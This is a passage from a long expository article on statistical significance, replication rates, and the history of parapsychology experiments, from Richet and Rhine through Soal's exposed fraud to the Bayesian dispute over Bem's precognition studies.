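Ioannidis (2007) answered that his equations work with any p-value and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He thought that in most research other than large randomized trials, fewer than half of the findings would be true even without bias.

A fixed bias term is reasonable for a faulty apparatus, which can produce a false result at any level of significance, but it overstates the effect of flexible analysis at stricter levels. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, the false positive rate with all four choices fell from 61% at the 0.05 level to 21.5% at 0.01, so very small p-values are harder to reach by trying different analyses. At the 0.05 rate, 900 false hypotheses would produce about 550 false positives. Even if the same choices revealed all 100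 real effects, only about 15% of the findings would be true.

Another weakness is the division of hypotheses into true and false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* questions this division. If Meehl was right that many effects in psychology are tiny but not zero, the division makes less sense for psychology than for psi.

The formula is correct, but "most" depends on base rates that nobody has measured directly. Repeating studies gives some indirect evidence about these rates, and a finding that is significant again is more likely to be true. If researchers repeated all 95 significant studies in the worked example with the same power, about 25 true findings and 2 false ones would be significant again, so 92% of the repeated findings would be true. Repetition only helps with errors due to chance, because a fault such as a loose cable can produce the same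 false result twice.

### How often do findings replicate?

The largest recent attempt to find out how often published findings replicate was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In the replication part, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated, both overall and in psychology. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

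"Replicated" has no single meaning, and the researchers compared 13 definitions. The success rate ranged from 29%, when the original effect had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, to 75%, when they combined the old and new data. The 75% is too high, because the combined data include the original results that the replications were supposed to check.

Laboratory biology did worse in the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, in which 56 Brazilian laboratories repeated experiments from their country's biomedical literature. The experiments used three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Of the 45 experiments in the main analysis, between 20% and 44% replicated, depending on the definition of replication, and the typical difference between groups shrank from 80% to 8%. Some of the replications had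 less power than planned because their measurements varied more than the original ones. But even among experiments with enough power, only 26% gave a significant result in the same direction as the original.

These projects followed a 2015 attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. Scientific American gives its success rate as 36%, which counts significant results, and The New York Times (2026) gives it as 39%, which reflects the replicators' judgement. SCORE's higher rate for psychology does not show that the field had improved, because the two projects chose their studies differently.

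### What a failed replication can mean

SCORE's result does not necessarily show that half of the original findings were false, though the worked example would produce a similar result. If researchers repeated the example's 95 findings with nearly perfect power, about 53% would replicate.

But a literature with no false findings could produce almost the same rate. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original studies had reported, so those effects were about 4.6 times the standard error. If every effect was real but only 40% as large as reported, in line with the fall from 0.25 to 0.10, the real effects would be about 1.8 standard errors, and only 45% of the replications would be significant. The original estimates would have been too large, probably because of the publication filter, but the effects would still be real.

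A false original finding does not show that anybody misused statistics either. The researchers in the worked example did everything properly and still got 45 false positives. Selecting only positive results for replication also guarantees some decline, because it favours studies whose results were inflated by chance.

The replication can also contain errors or test something slightly different. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus should use Obama again or the current president. In about 10% of the papers they examined, the replication was significant with a pattern opposite to the original. Chance should cause this in at most 2.5% of cases, so some of the studies must have contained errors or differed in ways that mattered. In Brazil, the laboratories departed from the agreed protocol in 95% of the replications, often because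 cells or animals did not behave as expected.

A failed replication is better evidence of misuse when there are other signs of it, such as a result that is significant only after an unusual exclusion of data. On its own, one failure mostly shows that researchers should have been less confident in the original finding.

### The argument over "significance"

In 2014 the statistician George Cobb pointed out a circle. Colleges taught the 0.05 level because scientists and journals used it, and scientists used it because colleges had taught it to them. His complaint helped to persuade the American Statistical Association to issue its first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, present its six principles, which say in essence that:

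- P-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model.
- They do not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
- Nobody should base a conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
- Proper inference requires full reporting of the analyses and how the researcher chose them.
- A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.
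- By itself, it is not a good measure of evidence about a hypothesis.

Wasserstein and Lazar admitted that none of this was new, but more than two dozen experts still took many months to agree on it. They debated at length whether the statement should call a p-value near 0.05 weak evidence, which it does. They left out power and alternative hypotheses to keep the statement simple. This is unfortunate, because readers need power and a base rate to work out how many findings are likely to be true.

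Parapsychologists had been interested in the subject for years. Jessica Utts, president of the American Statistical Association in 2016, had written a paper about the problems with p-values, including their dependence on sample size. She recalled in Amstat News' *The Story Behind the ASA Statement on P-Values* that somebody handed out T-shirts supporting her view at that year's Parapsychological Association conference.

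The statement also warns that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis. A blog post, *Case study*, describes a paper that broke this rule in an extreme way while trying to show that a new laboratory method gave the same results as an old one. The paper compared three measurements from each method, using a test based only on the ranks of the six values. There are 20 ways to choose three items out of six, so even if all the new values had been higher than all the old ones, the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05. The paper required a p-value below 0.05 to accept a difference, so the test was certain to give the desired result.

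Statisticians and scientists agreed much less about what to do next. Benjamin and 71 others proposed lowering the significance level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. In the worked example, this would reduce the false positives from 45 to between 4 and 5. With the same sample sizes, power would also fall from 50% to 20%, so researchers would detect 20 of the 100 real effects instead of 50. The share of findings that are true would still rise from 53% to about 82%. Keeping the power at 50% would take about twice as many participants.

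Others wanted no threshold at all. The American Statistical Association's *Editorial Calls Time on ‘Statistically Significant’ in Research* (2021) reports that in 2019 Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm wrote that it was time to stop using the term "statistically significant". They wanted researchers to give the p-value as a number and explain what it means in context. More than 800 scientists supported a similar appeal in a separate *Nature* article. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, who co-wrote that article, told *Scientific American* that a p-value of 0.05 is about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin.

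In *The ASA’s 2019 update on P-values and significance (ASA II)*, Haig (2019) was surprised that the editorial went so far. Many readers mistook it for the official policy of the American Statistical Association. The association's then president appointed a task force, which concluded in 2021 that significance tests make conclusions more rigorous when researchers apply and interpret them properly.

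Dropping the word "significant" would discourage people from treating p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite results, but it would do less about selection. If 1,000 research teams study effects that don't exist, a significance level of 0.005 leaves about five false findings, instead of the 50 expected at 0.05. Without any level, editors would still have to decide which of the 1,000 studies to print, and they could easily favour the largest effects.

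## What did early telepathy and card-guessing research teach about odds against chance?

In 1882 a group including the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick founded the Society for Psychical Research to investigate telepathy and similar claims. The Skeptic's Dictionary recounts that Sidgwick wanted evidence so strong that objectors would have to either admit they could not explain it or accuse the investigators of lying, cheating or idiocy. The society's first study, of a clergyman's four teenage daughters and a servant girl, ended in embarrassment when investigators found that the sisters had used signals. Guessing experiments improved on such demonstrations because anyone could calculate how often luck would produce a given score.

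### Richet's cards and Edgeworth's calculation

In 1884, the French physiologist Charles Richet published a card-guessing experiment in which one person drew a playing card at random and concentrated on it while another guessed its suit. *The origin of randomization* reports 789 hits in 2,927 trials. Chance alone would produce about 732 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 23.4, so the score was 2.4 standard deviations above expectation, with a two-sided p-value of 0.015.

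The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth tried to work out what such scores meant. According to Utts (1991), in *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology*, he started from Bayes' theorem and gave chance and "some additional agency" a prior probability of one half each. The posterior probability of chance is then

$$P(\text{chance}\mid\text{data})=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{chance})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{chance})+P(\text{data}\mid\text{agency})}$$

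If the other agency would make the data very probable, the denominator is close to 1. Edgeworth therefore took the small probability of the data under chance as a rough measure of the probability that chance had produced them.

This shortcut exaggerates the evidence, because no hypothesis makes a particular score like 789 very probable. The best-fitting alternative, a hit rate of 27%, has a Bayes factor of only about 19 against chance, so someone who starts at even odds should still give chance at least a 5% probability. Using the one-sided p-value of 0.8% instead would make chance look six times less likely. If every hit rate is equally likely under the alternative, the Bayes factor is about 2.6 in favour of chance.

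Edgeworth drew a more careful conclusion. For one set of the society's published results, he calculated a probability of 0.99996 against chance and called this a physical certainty. But he added that the calculation could not show whether the cause was "vulgar illusion or extraordinary law", and left that question to "general philosophy and common sense". Psychical researchers and their critics argued about that question for much of the next century.

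### Random order before Fisher

The odds of guessing correctly by luck are straightforward to calculate only if the targets are random. Edgeworth analysed an experiment in which one person made up strings of eight letters and another tried to guess them. People don't choose letters at random, so two people with similar habits will agree more often than they would if the letters were random. Drawing the targets from a shuffled deck removes this problem for a single guesser.

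Having many people guess at the same target doesn't remove the problem. In the Zenith Radio experiment, listeners posted their guesses at a random sequence of cards. Diaconis (1978) explains in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* that the results looked highly significant only because the calculation treated each listener's guesses as random. If thousands of people favour the same pattern and the target happens to resemble it, this calculation counts one coincidence thousands of times.

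The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in a 1988 history that randomization made particular sense in psychical research, because nobody knew which causes of variation to hold constant and the field was notorious for fraud. At about the same time as Richet, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow also used randomization, to test whether people could feel tiny differences in pressure. They shuffled cards to decide whether the second weight would be slightly heavier or lighter than the first. This sometimes produced long runs of the same change, but they accepted these because a subject who knew that the experimenters avoided long runs could use that knowledge to guess.

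John Coover, a psychologist at Stanford, added a control condition in the 1910s. A random procedure decided whether the sender looked at the card. If people guess equally well in both conditions, telepathy from the sender can't be helping them. Coover found a two-sided p-value of 0.0062 in one analysis, but attributed the result to chance because his threshold was 0.0000221. That is about 4.2 sigma, a stricter standard than particle physicists used half a century later.

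Psychical researchers did not invent randomization. Jamison (2019), in *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences*, traces its first apparent use to an 1835 trial of a homeopathic medicine. It is unclear how much Fisher learned from psychical researchers. Hacking thought that Fisher knew of their work but had a much more sophisticated idea of randomization. The historian of psychology Trudy Dehue argued that psychologists were assigning people to groups at random before Fisher randomized his field plots. Card-guessing experiments mainly needed an order that nobody could predict, but Fisher also wanted randomization to justify the estimate of error, as it did in his field trials.

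### Fisher's advice to psychical researchers

Diaconis notes that Fisher devised methods for giving credit to card guesses that were close but not exactly right. *The Statistical Method in Psychical Research* (Fisher, 1929), a later short article in the society's *Proceedings*, explained how to interpret significance tests.

*On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) includes a passage in which Fisher called the one-in-twenty level "arbitrary, but convenient" and denied that an investigator who used it would be deceived once in every twenty experiments. In his view, the test only identified which experiments to ignore, namely those that failed to reach significance. He also held psychical researchers to his rule that demonstrating a phenomenon takes an experiment that rarely fails. He left the question open, pending further investigation, when they had only isolated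 successes that nobody could reproduce.

This rule requires high power as well as repetition. The coin guesser with a true hit rate of 55% would need nearly 1,100 guesses to reach significance 95% of the time. That is a modest amount of work, so anyone who really had this ability could demonstrate it almost whenever asked.

Critics who ignore statistical power can demand too much replication. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel suggested that someone who got a result significant at 0.01 should be able to get two more. But even if each experiment had 80% power, all three would be significant only 51% of the time. Utts, who thinks the evidence as a whole shows an unexplained effect, found that scientists often judge replication by counting significant results. She told an audience about two imaginary professors whose theories predicted a success rate above the 25% expected by chance. Professor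 A ran two studies of 100 people each and got 33 and 36 successes, both significant. Professor B tested 200 people in ten small studies and got 71 successes, two more than A's total. About 20 people voted that A had demonstrated the theory, and one voted that B had.

### Rhine's 25 cards

J. B. Rhine began his card-guessing experiments at Duke University in 1930. His deck had 25 cards, five each of a circle, a cross, wavy lines, a square and a star. Someone guessing by chance should average five hits per run through the deck. If the guesses are independent, the standard deviation is √(25 × 1/5 × 4/5) = 2. Seven hits in one run would be unremarkable, but an average of seven over 100 runs would be ten sigma above expectation.

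Rhine published *Extra-Sensory Perception* in 1934, and critics soon attacked his statistics. The psychologist Chester Kellogg pointed out that the trials were not independent, because the deck always contained exactly five of each symbol. He was right, but the error made little difference. Someone who calls "star" 25 times always gets exactly five hits, while someone who calls each symbol five times has a standard deviation of 2.04, compared with 2 for independent trials. Using the larger figure would lower a ten-sigma result only to 9.8 sigma. Charles Stuart and Joseph Greenwood, who both worked with Rhine, also concluded in 1937 that the error made little difference.

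The Harvard mathematician E. V. Huntington thought another technical reply would only confuse the public. At his suggestion, Burton Camp, president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, gave the press a short statement in December 1937. It said that, "assuming that the experiments have been properly performed", Rhine's statistical analysis was essentially valid, and that any fair attack would have to be on grounds other than mathematics. Many people took this as an endorsement of the methods of ESP research, which Diaconis thought hard to justify.

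Camp's condition left out the most important question. *Extrasensory Perception Research Finding* reports that Rhine had done much of the research for the 1934 book under informal and sometimes poorly controlled conditions, though he had tightened them by 1940. The *odds against chance* in such experiments can be enormous if the guesser gets even a little information. Diaconis, who is a magician as well as a statistician, gives the best average scores that someone without ESP can achieve:

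| What the guesser learns after each guess | Best average per run | Total in 100 runs | Apparent significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 500 | None |
| Whether the guess was right | 6.63 | 663 | 8 sigma |
| Which card it was | 8.65 | 865 | 18 sigma |

A guesser who sees each card after guessing it can keep naming whichever symbol has the most cards left. One who learns only whether each guess was right needs a more complicated strategy. A sender may unintentionally reveal this information by looking pleased after every hit. Investigators who know exactly what the guesser learned can correct the score by subtracting the probability of being right at each guess, but they can't do this if they don't know that the sender's face gave anything away.

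### Feller's objections and the low scores

In 1940 William Feller, one of the century's leading probability theorists, spoke at Duke and raised three objections. He thought poor shuffling carried information from one run to the next, that unsuccessful experiments went unpublished, and that the experimenters had not fixed the number of trials in advance.

Greenwood and Stuart replied to all three, and Diaconis thinks they made the stronger case about shuffling. Feller had compared the orders of decks before and after a shuffle and found long runs of matching symbols, which he took as a sign of bad shuffling. Greenwood and Stuart answered that long matches are inevitable in a deck with only five symbols. They used a table of random numbers to generate orders of the deck and found similar matches.

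The researchers had put a normal deck of 25 cards, with five of each symbol, into random order. Feller thought they had drawn 25 symbols independently and somehow always ended up with five of each. That happens only about once in 480 attempts, so getting it every time would have been miraculous. In the third edition of his textbook, in 1968, Feller still described their arithmetic and experiments as having a "distinct tinge of the supernatural". His colleagues told Diaconis that the mistake was widely known.

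The mistake did not affect his objection about missing results. Irving Langmuir, who also discussed Rhine in his 1953 talk on pathological science, described a visit to Duke in the 1930s. Langmuir recalled Rhine saying that some people who disliked Rhine had deliberately guessed wrong to spite him. According to Langmuir, Rhine kept their low scores in his files but left them out of the average, and thought that including them would be misleading. This is one critic's recollection of an old conversation, so it can't show how much the practice affected Rhine's published results.

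Suppose people with no psychic ability complete 1,000 runs, and the experimenter leaves out every run with two hits or fewer. By chance, there should be about 98 of these. The remaining 902 runs would average 5.36 hits, and someone who didn't know about the missing runs would calculate a significance of more than five sigma.

### Soal's experiments

Samuel Soal, a London mathematician, seemed to have much stronger evidence. He had started as a sceptic, and his first card-guessing results were consistent with chance. Several years later he noticed that a guesser seemed to be naming the card two places further down the deck than the one the sender was looking at. Soal tested this on new data and found the same pattern. His best-known experiments, with Kathleen Goldney of the Society for Psychical Research, used a guesser called Basil Shackleton. He later reported success with another, Gloria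 Stewart.

Looking for patterns in old results is harmless if new results then test them. Diaconis saw a case without that test when a performer known as B.D. visited Harvard in 1972. Onlookers named the ace of spades and the three of hearts, then turned over cards from two shuffled decks in pairs. When one three of hearts appeared, B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the other was fourteen cards further down. This amazed the audience, but several other coincidences would also have impressed them, such as both aces of spades appearing together. Counting all of them, Diaconis put the probability of success at more than one in eight. He also saw B.D. cheat by sleight of hand, which the psychologists in the audience could not reconstruct afterwards.

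Soal's controls were much better than this, which made his results hard to dismiss. In a 1950 paper, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming" (quoted in Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2016, *A Skeptical Eye on Psi*).

### Price's accusation

George Price, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, agreed in 1955 that neither chance nor honest error could explain the best of these experiments. He concluded that fraud was more likely than telepathy. He took this argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that people should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Price described several ways Soal could have cheated, but had no direct evidence that he did.

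Price also wanted "just one experiment" that scientists would not have to accept on "faith in human honesty", according to Time's *Challenge to Psi*. It would take place before a committee of twelve people, most of them hostile to parapsychology.

*Science* published several replies in January 1956. The most searching was by Paul Meehl, who later described the paradox about significance tests in psychology, and the philosopher Michael Scriven. *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (Meehl and Scriven, 1956) argued that Price had to assume both that ESP contradicts modern science and that modern science is complete and correct. Someone with the same attitude could have called Albert Michelson and Edward Morley liars when their experiment on the speed of light conflicted with the physics of the time. Meehl and Scriven also thought the committee was pointless, because by Price's own reasoning people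 should sooner believe that all its members were lying than that the experiment had worked.

Price (1956), in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, answered that a larger committee would solve that problem. This is reasonable, because twelve sceptics are much less likely to join in a deception than one enthusiast. Price noted that Rhine and Soal had both rejected the proposed tests without finding a technical fault in them. Soal thought a success would convince people only temporarily. Rhine said an earlier experiment had met a similar challenge without convincing the challengers, but Price replied that it had lacked the outside supervision they had asked for.

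The physicist Percy Bridgman, however, would sooner doubt his own understanding of probability than believe in ESP. Price pointed out that Soal had alternated between runs where the sender knew the cards and runs where the sender didn't. The scores were above chance only when the sender knew. A flaw in probability theory should have affected both kinds of run. The difference in scores is good evidence against chance, but it does not favour telepathy over fraud, because a dishonest sender would also need to know the card to signal it.

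Better recording could have made fraud harder. Skinner suggested simple recording devices in 1948, while Soal was still getting results with Mrs. Stewart. Soal wrote what he called "a calm, but perfectly devastating reply" and did not adopt the devices.

### Markwick's evidence

Price (1972) apologized for his accusation in *Apology to Rhine and Soal*, writing that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine. In 1978, Betty Markwick published strong evidence that he had been right about Soal.

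Soal used lists of random numbers to decide which card the sender would look at. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports that Markwick found long sequences of digits repeated in these lists. Some of the repeated sequences contained extra digits, which tended to coincide with hits. Without the extra digits, the scores fell to chance. Soal might have repeated sequences innocently by reusing a small stock of random numbers, but adding digits to match the guesses would explain why the extra digits coincided with hits. Markwick concluded that all of Soal's card-guessing experiments "must, as the evidence stands, be discredited".

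Fraud of this kind would have required changing only a small share of the numbers. Mrs. Stewart scored 9,410 hits in 37,100 trials, when about 7,420 were expected by chance. A cheat could have produced her score by turning about 2,490 targets, or one in every fifteen, into certain hits and leaving the rest to chance.

Markwick had to compare the lists with each other to discover this. No calculation of the odds against chance could have revealed it, and the digits would have looked just as random if the score had been higher.

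### Three explanations for Mrs. Stewart's scores

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used these scores to explain why so many people stayed unconvinced. In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, from his book *Probability Theory*, he starts with only two hypotheses. The first is chance, with a hit rate of 20%. Under chance, the standard deviation is √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 77.05 hits, so Mrs. Stewart's surplus of 1,990 hits is 25.8 standard deviations.

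The second is telepathy that gives a hit rate of 25.36%, the rate she achieved. The Bayes factor for telepathy over chance is then

$$\left(\frac{0.2536}{0.2}\right)^{9410}\times\left(\frac{0.7464}{0.8}\right)^{27690}\approx 10^{136}$$

Jaynes's figures are right apart from rounding. He also warns that the normal distribution is unreliable so far from the mean, and using it would inflate the Bayes factor by a factor of more than 10^8. Choosing the hit rate after seeing the data also favors telepathy, but an alternative hypothesis that treats all hit rates as equally likely would divide the Bayes factor by less than 200. Almost any prior would leave chance with a negligible probability.

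This calculation assumes that either chance or telepathy must have produced the report. Jaynes therefore adds a third hypothesis, which he calls deception. It includes honest mistakes in recording, selective reporting, a guesser with a hidden mirror, and fraud by the experimenter. For telepathy and deception, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{telepathy}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{deception}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{telepathy})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{deception})}\times\frac{P(\text{telepathy})}{P(\text{deception})}$$

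If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This is true whether the score is 5 or 25.8 sigma above chance.

Jaynes gave telepathy a prior of about 1 in 10 billion. Suppose a reader agrees and gives error or deception a prior of 1 in 1,000. The table shows how that reader's probabilities would change if the guesser kept scoring at Mrs. Stewart's rate and the last two hypotheses both predicted exactly that rate:

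| Guesses | Chance | Error or deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 94% | 6% | 1 in 155 million |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% | 1 in 12 million |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | Effectively 0 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10 million |

After 2,000 guesses, the reader is sure that something other than chance is responsible. The next 35,100 guesses do nothing for telepathy.

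The weakest part of this calculation is the prior for deception. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, quotes Jeffreys's wish for a prior that took account of "previous information on human mendacity", which he thought nobody had collected in a useful form. But the argument only requires a judgement that error or deception is more likely than telepathy, not an exact figure. Jaynes admits that treating the trials as independent is also too simple. Someone who sees a steady surplus in the first few hundred guesses should suspect a systematic cause and expect the surplus to continue.

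### Why the same scores can divide people

Jaynes's calculation doesn't quite support his claim that sensational reports have the opposite of their intended effect. In the table, the probability of telepathy rises a thousandfold, although it stays tiny. The reader becomes much more suspicious, but no less willing to believe in telepathy.

Readers can still end up much further apart than they began. A believer who initially gives telepathy a 10% probability and deception 0.1% would be 99% sure of telepathy after seeing Mrs. Stewart's scores from 37,100 guesses. The doubter would be almost certain of error or fraud, even though both started out thinking that chance was the most likely explanation and that deception was improbable.

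The scores can even move two people in opposite directions if deception predicts them better than telepathy does. A very steady surplus might be an example, if real telepathy would probably come and go. Suppose both readers agree that the data are ten times as probable under deception as under telepathy, and that chance could not produce them:

| Reader | Telepathy before | Deception before | Telepathy after |
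|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the experimenter | 10% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Distrusts the experimenter | 1% | 20% | 0.5% |

Both readers have used Bayes' theorem correctly and agree on what the data mean. They differ only in what they believed beforehand, and more data from the same experimenter would not resolve that difference.

### Can any experiment convince a doubter?

Meehl and Scriven complained that this argument lets a sceptic dismiss any result as fraud, however many people witness it. The complaint would be fair if the sceptic gave telepathy a prior of zero, because no data can raise that. Borsboom and colleagues recommend always leaving a little probability for a hypothesis one doubts, a principle that the statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Believers should likewise leave some probability that psi does not exist.

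A doubter whose prior is above zero could be persuaded by an experiment that would probably fail if the first result came from error or deception. Suppose the doubter in the longer table, who now thinks deception is 10 million times as likely as telepathy, helps to design a new test. Independent sceptics choose the targets, machines record every guess, and the two sides agree on the analysis beforehand. The test has an 80% chance of success if telepathy is real, and a 0.1% chance if any success would have to come from error or deception.

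One success multiplies the odds for telepathy by 0.8/0.001, or 800. Three successes multiply them by 800³, about 512 million, bringing them to about 51 to 1 in favor. Multiplying the odds this way requires the three tests to be independent. If the same person could tamper with all of them, or all three used the same faulty machine, the second and third successes would add much less.

Scientists have accepted surprising claims in this way. Jaynes and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, found that a Bayesian method could extract far more detail from certain signals than the usual method. The improvement was so large that other researchers did not believe it at first. Jaynes and Bretthorst then gave away their computer programs, which let doubters try the method on their own data. Educated people in the eighteenth century had likewise dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until scientists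 studied fragments from a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803.

Price proposed his committee for the same purpose. He wanted people who distrusted the experimenters to be able to check the result themselves. Later parapsychologists let computers choose targets and record guesses, which made some of the old tricks much harder but left researchers free to choose how to analyse the results.

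## What did the dispute over Bem's precognition experiments show?

Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, published *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) in one of psychology's leading journals. The paper described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of the experiments gave significant evidence that people respond to events that have not happened yet. Bem used the same statistical methods as most psychologists, so readers who rejected his conclusion had to ask why they trusted other papers that relied on those methods.

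### Ordinary tasks in reverse order

Bem took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. Practising words normally helps people recall them. In Bem's version, students took the recall test first and then practised some of the words, which a computer had picked at random. They recalled more of the words they were about to practise than of the others. People also judge whether a picture is pleasant faster if they have just seen a word that matches it. When Bem showed the word after the judgement instead, students were still 15 milliseconds faster on the matching trials. When the word came first, the same students were 23.6 milliseconds faster.

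Bem kept the experiments simple so that others could repeat them. Each session took less than half an hour and needed only a desktop computer. The Society for Psychical Research quotes his earlier hope for a demonstration of psi that could be "replicated by any competent experimenter – including a skeptical one".

In Experiment 1, each of 100 students saw two curtains on a screen 36 times and clicked on the one they thought hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. Some pictures were erotic, and Bem expected students to find these more often than chance would allow. They found 828 out of 1,560, or 53.1%, when chance would give about 780, a surplus of about half a hit per student. The one-sided p-value was 0.007, which Bem rounded to 0.01.

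Bem measured the size of the effect by dividing the students' average surplus by the standard deviation of their scores. This measure, called d, was 0.25. Across all nine experiments it averaged 0.22, and the combined result was 6.66 sigma.

The hit rate on the other pictures was 49.8%. Bem argued that a faulty random number generator would have raised the scores on both kinds of picture, since the computer mixed them at random. This is a good argument against a fault in the equipment, but the difference between the two kinds of picture was only just significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.031.

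Bem also considered other psychic explanations. If a formula generates the positions, a clairvoyant student could in principle read the next one from the computer. If a physical device generates them, a student could influence the device by thought. He got positive results with both kinds of generator and concluded that precognition was the best single explanation.

### Fishing expeditions and casinos

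In a critical comment in the same journal, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) objected that Bem had mixed exploring the data with testing hypotheses. Bem had once advised psychologists to look at their data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition". Wagenmakers and colleagues did not object to this, as long as researchers used new data to test what they found.

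Bem's Experiment 1 used erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures. A researcher who would have reported an effect for any of the five types would have a false positive rate of 23%. Multiplying the p-value by five corrects for this. The corrected one-sided p-value is 0.034, which is still significant, but the two-sided one is about 0.07, which is not. Bem wrote that erotic pictures were the main hypothesis, in which case no correction is necessary, but nobody else can check this because the experiment was not preregistered.

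Other experiments allowed similarly flexible analysis. Bem compared men with women, transformed the response times in two ways, and tried different numbers of exposures to a picture. In Experiment 2, he changed the order of the pictures after 100 sessions, ran 50 more, and combined all 150. He also wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 participants for each experiment, but Experiment 9 had 50.

Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. That limits the scope for inventing a new hypothesis each time. Replication Index's *Why Wagenmakers is Wrong*, a 2018 psychology blog post, makes the more serious charge that Bem merged several small studies with promising trends into one dataset to reach significance. If he chose which studies to merge after seeing their results,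 the p-values are meaningless.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also objected to Bem's one-sided tests, but these made little difference. With two-sided tests, seven of the nine experiments would still have been significant, if the two parts of Experiment 6 count as one test.

Wagenmakers and colleagues considered what Bem's 53.1% success rate would mean in a casino. A gambler who predicted red or black at roulette with that success rate would win 51.7% of bets, after allowing for the zero, on which the casino wins. Starting with €100 and always betting €10, the gambler would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. They thought such a psychic could bankrupt every casino before anyone noticed.

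The probability is right, but the gambler gains only about 33 cents per spin on average. Winning €1 million would take about three million spins, or nearly six years of nonstop play at one spin a minute. A believer can also reply that the effect was found with erotic pictures, not roulette wheels. Still, a large and general psychic ability would be hard to reconcile with casino profits, which matters for the choice of prior.

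### How the prior changed the answer

Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalyzed Bem's results with a default Bayesian t-test. Their prior on effect size was a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very wide tails. Of ten tests from the nine experiments, one gave substantial evidence for psi on Jeffreys's scale, and three gave substantial evidence against it. The evidence from the other six was too weak to support either conclusion.

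Bem and colleagues replied that this prior was unrealistic. It gives a 57% probability to effect sizes of at least 0.8 in either direction. In Experiment 1, an effect size of 0.8 would mean a hit rate of about 60%. They argued that if psi were that strong, nobody would still be debating whether it exists.

They used a normal distribution centred on zero, with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5. They based it on effect sizes in psychology and earlier psi experiments, and called it "knowledge-based". The table gives Bayes factors for psi over chance, so numbers below 1 favour chance:

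| Experiment | One-sided p-value | Default prior | Knowledge-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 0.007 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2. Avoiding unpleasant pictures | 0.009 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3. Priming | 0.006 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4. Priming, repeated | 0.023 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5. Habituation | 0.014 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6. Habituation, repeated | 0.009 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7. Boredom | 0.096 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
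| 8. Recall | 0.029 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9. Recall, repeated | 0.002 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine, multiplied | | 0.63 | 13,669 |

Experiment 1 shows where the difference comes from. Its observed effect was d = 0.25, with a standard error s of 0.1, so z, the effect in standard errors, was 2.5. Only true effects fairly close to 0.25 would make such a result likely. The Bayes factor therefore depends mainly on f(0.25), the height of the prior's curve at that point:

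$$\text{Bayes factor} \approx f(0.25)\times s\sqrt{2\pi}\times e^{z^2/2} \approx f(0.25)\times 5.9$$

The default curve has a height of 0.30 there, and the knowledge-based curve has a height of 0.93. These heights give approximate Bayes factors of 1.8 and 5.5, close to the exact figures in the table. The default prior puts so much of its probability on huge effects that it gives effects like the one Bem observed only a third as much as the knowledge-based prior does.

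A factor of three hardly matters in one experiment, but multiplied across nine it becomes 3⁹, or about 20,000, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.63 and 13,669.

Bem and colleagues had the better argument about the prior. Anyone who thinks that psychics would ruin casinos should expect psi to be weak if it exists, and should not put more than half of the probability on large effects. Wagenmakers and colleagues had tried other priors and called their conclusion robust, but Bem and colleagues said those priors were all wide too. A narrower Cauchy prior, with 90% of its probability on effect sizes between −0.5 and 0.5, gives a combined Bayes factor of 1,964 for psi. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers says the group wrote a further rebuttal but never submitted it to a journal, and still stands by its arguments.

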